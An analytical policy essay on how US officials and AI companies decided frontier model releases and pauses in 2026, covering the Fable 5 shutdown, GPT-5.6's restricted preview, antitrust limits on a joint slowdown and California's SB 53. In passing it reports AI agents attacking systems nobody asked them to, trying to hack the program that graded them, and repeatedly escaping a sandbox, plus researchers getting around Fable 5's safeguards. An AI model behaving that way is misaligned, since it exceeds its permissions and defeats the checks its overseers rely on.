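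The partner stage resembles Project Glasswing, except that officials help choose the partners. The 30 days run before the partners get the model, though some press reports wrongly said they run before its public release. Just Security points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have privileged access. In principle, a model could stay with the government and its partners indefinitely. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside the process.

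Taking part was voluntary. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. Before that date they intervened in two companies' releases.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had spent weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Amazon researchers still found a way to make the model do security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised its concerns with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

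On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from both models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the threat. The company had seen a demonstration of the Amazon method, which, as far as it could tell, uncovered a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But a senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

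The government may have had better evidence than it shared. Anthropic also had an interest in playing down the problem, since it was selling the model to a very large number of people. It had warned at launch that no developer could yet block every such trick, and it argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. Without a written finding, the public could not weigh these accounts against each other.

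Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days of private negotiation. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The export order had led to an agreement that also covered future releases. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council says that export controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and that the Commerce Department often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department published no such explanation in this case, so other developers could not learn what would satisfy officials.

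### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

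OpenAI's results support that comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while generating a third as much text. OpenAI had planned an open launch anyway. It judged that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. That kept it below the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework.

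Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a similarly capable model. Safeguards may have improved since then, and Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Still, when developers can reach such different decisions about similar dangers, there is a good case for a public body to examine both decisions.

On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners. It is not entirely clear who chose them. Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved about 20 companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because approval implies a veto, whereas sharing a list may be only a courtesy. Axios's account seems more likely, since Semafor also described the partners as government-approved and Axios reported that OpenAI had not expected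 officials to approve each customer.

Further tests followed at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Without a description, other developers could not learn from any changes that made the model safer, and nobody outside the talks could tell whether officials had asked for something unrelated to safety.

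OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest route to a full release, but it did not want the process to become the "long-term default". It argued that restrictions also kept the model from people who defend computer systems. Altman was more positive in July, saying that government testing was good if the process was understandable, fair and quick. The 13-day delay was fairly short, but outsiders could not judge whether the process was fair because the government had not published any rules for it.

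### The unpublished framework

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. One source said that future early-access programmes would need explicit government approval of each partner, which cast doubt on whether Project Glasswing and Daybreak would continue.

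The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of access to new models. The president's June order had limited the clearinghouse to software flaws and had left developers and officials to choose partners jointly. If the source is right, the administration took more power than the order described.

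Officials finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the big developers had read the rules, but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. Developers that know the rules can prepare for a review while still training a model, but their smaller rivals have to guess what the review will require.

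Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the Atlantic Council distinguishes a test's technical details from the criteria for restricting a model. The government could keep the details classified and still publish which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

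In October, Conner wrote in the online law journal Lawfare that basic facts about the framework remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question was of particular interest to Britain. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute could test them. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

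### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The White House denies that it runs a licensing system, in which companies need government approval to release a product. When news outlets reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The review is legally voluntary, so a developer that declined it would not be breaking the June order. An executive order can direct government agencies, but a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. The order cites no specific statute for the review, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains the order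 to members of Congress, also describes the oversight as voluntary and short of licensing.

Conner makes his fullest case that the arrangement is de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standard a model has to meet, choose who gets it early and influence when the public can have it. He thinks developers comply because the Fable 5 order showed them that officials could take a company's best models off the market in one evening. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, and cooperating led to a 13-day delay. That was better than Anthropic's nineteen-day shutdown, so companies had a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty.

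The threat does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before the Fable 5 order, and it may have cooperated partly because it shared their concerns. But critics with very different politics agree with Conner about the result. The Center for American Progress leans left, while on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order was establishing an involuntary approval system. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that any administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers, because it can block their revenue.

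The White House official is right that no law requires permission, but Conner is also right that a developer would be taking a serious risk by going ahead without it. The practice seems to have lasted, since Hashim and colleagues described it as current in December.

Informal control is also harder to challenge than a formal licence. A company can ask a court to overturn an order, but if it challenges a request it agreed to, officials can reply that it acted voluntarily. The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If a developer sued anyway, the officials it sued would still review its next model.

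*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order supplies a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a workable mandatory system would need. Congress could build on such a test even if it rejected the rest of the order. The test's value would depend on who ran it and whether they could report an unwelcome result.

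### The independence of the government's testers

CAISSI, as the testing centre is now called, is poorly placed to resist pressure. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has run both since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a tenth of what Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

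In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The same two offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

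There is a reasonable case for the move. The centre had little money and no permanent leader, and being closer to the president might help with both problems. Civil servants in a democracy also have to answer to elected officials. Someone must pass their findings to the people who act on them, and the Fable 5 episode suggests the government's own channels were not working well.

Winning an election does not help a president find out whether a model can hack into a power station. The critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Conner's concern about retaliation raises the opposite risk, that an administration that disliked a company could exaggerate a danger. While CAISSI's reports stay secret, outsiders cannot detect either kind of interference.

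The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more protection than CAISI because the Senate confirms its members and it has its own legal powers. CAISI cannot restrict a model. The Atlantic Council would make CAISI the government's lead evaluator and let the Commerce Department's export-control office restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. This would separate measuring a danger from acting on it. CAISI would need a larger budget, a confirmed director and staff who could contradict the White House without losing their jobs.

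### Whether an election is enough

Anthropic had no public mandate to restrict Mythos, but it announced the restriction and gave its reasons. The administration acted for an elected president, but it had no statute for its review, published no criteria and offered no appeal. Whether Anthropic or the administration had the better right to decide depends partly on what winning an election authorises a president to do.

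American voters elected Trump but not Anthropic's executives, so he has a much better claim to be one of Erman and Furendal's democratic agents. He could also act within weeks, when Congress had passed nothing. If a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, a government that waited a year for a statute would be neglecting the people who elected it.

But voters elect a president to carry out the laws and use the powers the Constitution gives the office, not every power that might prove useful, and there is little sign that they had endorsed this one. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Conner considers modest compared with the system that replaced it. Presidents have to respond to dangers that nobody discussed in a campaign, and Mythos was one, but they need to explain themselves afterwards because voters can't judge a policy whose terms are secret.

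By Pettit's tough-luck test, a company that loses early access to a model should be able to put this down to bad luck under fair rules. Without published criteria, it can't rule out favouritism. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. On Pettit's view, the power to do this is objectionable even if no one uses it.

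Election alone therefore does not make these decisions legitimate, but it does make the government a better candidate than a company to hold the power once a legislature has defined and limited it. Until then, choosing the customers is much harder to justify than a delay of a few weeks for testing, because it lets officials hand out a valuable advantage. The delay treats all customers alike and ends soon.

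It is also hard to say who made the decisions. The Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. Officially, the companies still decide when to release their models. If a model that went through this process caused a disaster, officials could say they never approved it, and the company could say it did everything they asked.

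The available checks were weak or slow. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it would have risked an order like the one Anthropic received. Anthropic could have gone to court but negotiated instead. Congress could replace the arrangement, and members have introduced bills to do so. Despite the dispute, proposed solutions overlap. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, and the Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

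The Atlantic Council has the most detailed proposal for emergencies. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, the Fable 5 shutdown might still have happened and could have lasted just as long, but Congress would have seen the evidence by 14 June and Anthropic could have contested it.

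People abroad shared the danger and also bore much of the burden of the restrictions, since the agreement that ended the Fable 5 shutdown reserved Mythos 5 for American organisations. A French hospital could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, even though attackers might soon find them with other tools. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a model that had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC, and the White House has no say over its release. Other governments could test American models themselves, as Britain does with far more money than CAISSI has, but the White House wants them to wait until its own officials have finished testing.

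## Pausing: company pledges and the government's objection to a slowdown

A company that delays a release still has the finished model, which its staff can use to build the next one. A pause goes further, because the company stops or slows the training itself. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety work fell behind, and in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one. In September the heads of four leading AI companies said progress should slow down. President Trump replied that AI needed no new controls and that the government already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

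### Anthropic's first pause trigger

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which a developer must stop or slow training or release. Anthropic wrote one into its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

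Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. If Anthropic could train a model in six months but needed a year to protect it against theft, for example, the pledge would have required it to wait the additional six months.

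The pledge would have been hardest to keep at the fourth safety level, because Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for it. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic warned that these safeguards might depend on unsolved research, such as examining a model's inner workings to show that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic. If that research had failed, the pledge could have stopped Anthropic's training indefinitely while other companies continued theirs.

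### The 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, keeps two promises to delay but makes them depend on competitors. They apply only when Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals, or when all its rivals can show that their models are safe and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race between careless companies. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, and neither Anthropic nor one of the rivals can show that its models are safe. Anthropic may continue, because it is not well ahead and not every rival is safe. The 2023 wording would have required it to stop if it could not meet its own safety procedures, whatever its rivals did. The change also explains why Anthropic could reach its research threshold in November 2026 without halting any work.

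Anthropic's reasons were partly about competition. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Ulysses had a crew with orders not to untie him, but nobody outside Anthropic could hold the company to its pledge, so the pledge was always weaker than it sounded.

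Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. A commenter on the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant the pledge to depend on its competitors, it could have said so in 2023. Anthropic had announced from the start that the policy would "evolve over time". That answers the charge that it broke its own rules, but it is a weaker answer to people who relied on the pledge, because a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping becomes expensive.

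### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would have to stop developing a Critical model if the required safeguards were missing, which is close to a pause trigger. The framework's exception for when rivals are less careful also applies to this promise.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reaches a threshold, the company cannot release it until a committee accepts a written argument that it is safe. This rule controls when people may use the model more than when training must stop. None of the three companies now has an unconditional pledge to pause.

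### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories knew the work firsthand, and their request could hurt their employers' business, so the letter is fairly good evidence that their concern was sincere.

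Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

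Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

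Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, though his company used the years in between to become a leading AI developer.

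*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right" (both quoted in *'Dario is right'*, Brewster, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but that was the only step Anthropic had taken on by itself. The actual limits on progress depended on an agreement that the companies had not made and were not sure they could legally make.

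### What Trump threatened

Trump answered on Truth Social on Monday 14 September that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things and would continue to do so. He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) and *'Traitors beware'* (Raw Story, 2026) quote this part of the post and link to the original.

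Trump went on to describe a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said it pleased only China. He ended by telling "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) reads the post as a threat to use the government's powers against companies that tried to slow down.

That reading goes further than Trump's words, since he did not write that he would prosecute a company for slowing down. In context, the sentence about criminal power supports his claim that new rules are unnecessary because the government can already punish misconduct. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* presented the post mainly as a rejection of new guardrails. Trump's post of 19 September fits this milder reading. In it, he promised to form an "AI Force" and suggested that the existing criminal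 and civil justice system could deal with bad behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

Still, an executive who had just called for a slowdown had reason to feel threatened. Trump named Amodei, mentioned criminal power and warned traitors in a single post, three months after his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, had also opened an inquiry into AI's harms to consumers, which it disclosed at the end of September. Nobody has shown that the inquiry was punishment for the call to slow down. But a company could not be sure how officials would react if it slowed down, and that uncertainty alone might discourage it from doing so.

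### One company stopping alone

A company doesn't need anyone's permission to stop its own training. In *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again*, Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep agents away from outside systems. OpenAI's ownership of its computers was enough to justify the pause, because stopping exposed nobody outside the company to a new danger. The pause raised no antitrust problem, since competition law generally lets a company decide on its own to produce less.

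A pause by one company works best against dangers from its own models. If OpenAI's agents keep escaping, a pause at OpenAI protects people from them whatever its rivals do. It does much less to slow the whole industry, because other developers carry on and may hire the researchers and win the customers that OpenAI loses.

### Why companies would rather slow down together

An example shows why each company might want a slowdown and still not start one. Suppose each of four developers could cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point by slowing down. Each slowdown would reduce expected damage by $10 billion a year, but the developer would save only $0.5 billion of that, because it would bear only 5% of the damage itself.

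- **One developer slows alone.** It loses $4 billion in sales to its rivals and saves $0.5 billion, so it is $3.5 billion worse off.
- **All four slow down.** Each saves 4 × $0.5 billion = $2 billion. Customers have nowhere else to go, so each loses only $1 billion in sales and comes out $1 billion ahead.
- **Three slow down and one cheats.** The cheat still saves 3 × $0.5 billion = $1.5 billion, loses no sales and takes some of its rivals' customers.

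All four developers prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would do best by continuing while the others slow down, so they need a way to detect and punish cheating. Amodei's embedded evaluators could detect it. Punishing it is harder, because a court will not enforce an illegal agreement between competitors.

The example also shows why a pact between the companies might be too weak. The joint slowdown prevents $40 billion of expected damage, but only $8 billion of that would have fallen on the developers. If the slowdown cost each developer $3 billion instead of $1 billion, they would refuse it, even though the public would still gain far more than the developers lost. A public authority can count all of the damage and can force a company to comply when it would rather cheat. This is the main collective-action argument for giving the decision to governments, and it holds even if every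 executive is honest.

### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn a "naked restraint", an agreement whose only purpose is to limit competition, without a detailed inquiry into its effects. They judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A joint slowdown is hard to defend under either test, because its main benefit, fewer disasters, is not a benefit to competition.

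The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety gains against lost competition. The same expert feared that once officials accepted one outside justification, other industries would offer their own.

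Whether an agreement between companies is lawful depends largely on what they agree to do. If they share a method for testing whether agents can escape, each can still build as fast as it likes. If they all promise to pass that test before training a larger model, some will be delayed, but a company with better safeguards can still get ahead. If they agree that nobody will train a larger model before 2028, they remove competition. Sharing a test would probably be lawful, and a pause until 2028 would be very hard to defend. Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could fall anywhere between the two.

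The companies' statements led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers see the public exchange of 12 September as the main act of coordination and expect a slowdown to make their subscriptions less valuable. Similar public statements by four executives are weak evidence of a binding deal, since rivals may reach the same view independently. However, Altman had told Fortune that the companies might be close to announcing a pact, which did not help their case.

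Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. But OpenAI still asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Altman's reply is consistent with that request if some safety work is clearly lawful but the legality of an agreed slowdown is unclear. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

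Officials and politicians were hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

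The available remedies offer different amounts of protection:

- **Guidance.** The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance of this kind. It would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.
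- **An exemption.** Congress could protect certain agreements from private lawsuits as well. The risk is that companies would use the protection to keep out rivals or raise prices.
- **A public rule.** If a law set the pace, companies would be obeying it instead of making a deal with one another.

The best solution would combine company proposals with public approval, as Congress did when it fixed its 1935 coal law. Developers could propose tests and delays, and an agency would decide whether the public needed them. But an American law would not settle the matter abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the companies had nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe, where competition law also applies to them.

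### Karpf's objection to Amodei

The communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that the race between AI companies is dangerous and that Amodei is probably sincere, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown on its terms might preserve its lead. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way, and the history of its pause pledge gives some support for this.

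Karpf is also doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires their presence and can punish the bank. Evaluators would work at Anthropic by the company's invitation. If they earned far less than the staff beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned as much, the money might come from people invested in its success. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

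This is a strong objection to relying on the evaluators alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's whole plan, since he asked governments to require the same access at every frontier company, and a public body could pay and protect the evaluators. Karpf's point about motives is also weaker against a company that stops on its own than against one that wants to set limits for its competitors. Anthropic's advice may be good even if Anthropic profits from it, but someone without Anthropic's interests should decide whether others have to follow it.

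### A halt ordered by the state

A government order could apply to every developer in its territory, punish violators and avoid the antitrust problem. It could also do more damage than a company's mistake, because a needless halt would stop careful developers along with careless ones, and an official who feared blame might be slow to lift it. The order therefore needs clear legal conditions, evidence that a court can examine and a date when it expires unless officials renew it.

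No American statute gives the government power over the pace of AI development. The June order against Anthropic dealt with access to finished models and rested on a doubtful reading of export law. A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and in November Amodei proposed principles for a separate law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September, though, the companies were asking for help from an administration that did not want a slowdown.

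### Competition with China

The administration's best argument is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Trump wrote on 14 September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If American companies slowed and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese government might gain the stronger tools for cyber attack and war. Judging that danger is part of national defence, which is a government's job. The government also has intelligence about foreign programmes that no company can match.

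Some of the evidence for this view was thin. Trump claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Members of the administration also disagreed about the companies' motives. Trump asked why an industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them, whereas Ferguson thought they wanted it because it would protect them.

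Competition from China still limits what a slowdown among democracies can achieve. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress while their Chinese rivals make twelve, so the lead shrinks from nine months to three. After eighteen months the lead is gone, and the slowdown has delayed American progress by nine months, the length of the original lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the lead is shorter than that, he needs China to slow down too, which is why his third step matters so much.

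Two things could reduce what the United States would lose by slowing down. Chinese developers may learn partly from American models and published methods, in which case they would slow down as well. And a lead is worth less if the leader cannot control what it has built. An American model that escaped could do enormous damage in the United States, however far behind China was. The administration would have a much better case if it had openly compared the danger of losing control with the danger of losing its lead. Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", which suggests that he had given that danger no weight.

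### Whether a government may forbid restraint

An elected government is entitled to decide against ordering a slowdown. That decision requires weighing the risk of AI against the risk of falling behind China, and officials who can be voted out have a better claim to make it than executives do. The government is also entitled to enforce antitrust law against a joint slowdown, since Congress made that law for every industry to protect customers from powerful companies acting together.

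Punishing one company for slowing down on its own is much harder to justify. An order to speed up would make the company expose strangers to something it believes is dangerous. It would also force people to invent a product, which goes well beyond stopping them from selling one. Exceptions can arise when a company owes the government work under a contract, when hospitals depend on a service it wants to withdraw, or in wartime, when presidents can require manufacturers to fill defence orders first. These cases mostly concern existing products, and a general duty to keep developing more advanced AI would be new.

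If Congress wanted to impose that duty, it would need to do so openly, with a stated purpose, limits and access to the courts. A hint on social media has none of those protections. It also fails Pettit's tough-luck test, because a company that slowed down and then faced an investigation could not tell whether it had broken a rule or annoyed the president. Even a statute might be unwise, because engineers are often the first to notice that a system is unsafe.

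Polls offer little support for the administration's objection to a slowdown. Austin cites one in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Polls don't bind the government, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned China. But an administration that claims to speak for the public when it rejects a slowdown should have more evidence of public support than its victory in an earlier election on other issues.

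### Who decided the pace

Each company decided how fast to train its models, and in September Trump decided that the federal government would not make them slow down. The companies relied on their ownership of the models, which is enough to justify a pause but is a poor justification for continuing at a speed their own leaders considered unsafe. Trump's election entitled him to set his administration's policy and oppose new laws, but not to punish companies for lawfully slowing down, a power he had not clearly claimed.

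Boards of directors could have slowed their own companies, and judges could have stopped an illegal pact. Only Congress could have set a common pace for all American developers, though overriding a presidential veto would have taken two-thirds of both houses. The existing checks therefore mainly kept companies from slowing down together and did very little to stop them all from going too fast.

People in every country, including those who had never used an AI model, bore the risk of an accident or attack. A slowdown would have put a different group at risk, patients who might die waiting for a treatment that faster progress would have delivered. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Neither group took part in the discussion.

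## Disclosure: California's SB 53 and the withheld cryptography findings

Outside checks on a company's thresholds, releases and pauses depend on what the company discloses. In January 2026, California's SB 53 began requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. But that December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, had told the US government first and would keep the details secret.

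### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would choose their own safety practices and disclose enough for others to check them. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They have to do four things:

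- **Publish a safety framework and follow it.** The framework must cover the company's thresholds and safeguards, its security, its use of outside testers and the risks of models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain it.
- **Publish a report with each new model.** The report summarises the company's tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.
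- **Tell the state about internal use.** The company sends the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses itself. The default is every three months, but the company may specify another reasonable schedule.
- **Make no materially false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

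SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because the harm must come from a single incident, 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each by a model would not meet the definition, even though they would total $2 billion.

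A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could therefore set a reckless threshold, publish it and still comply, although publication would at least let critics read it.

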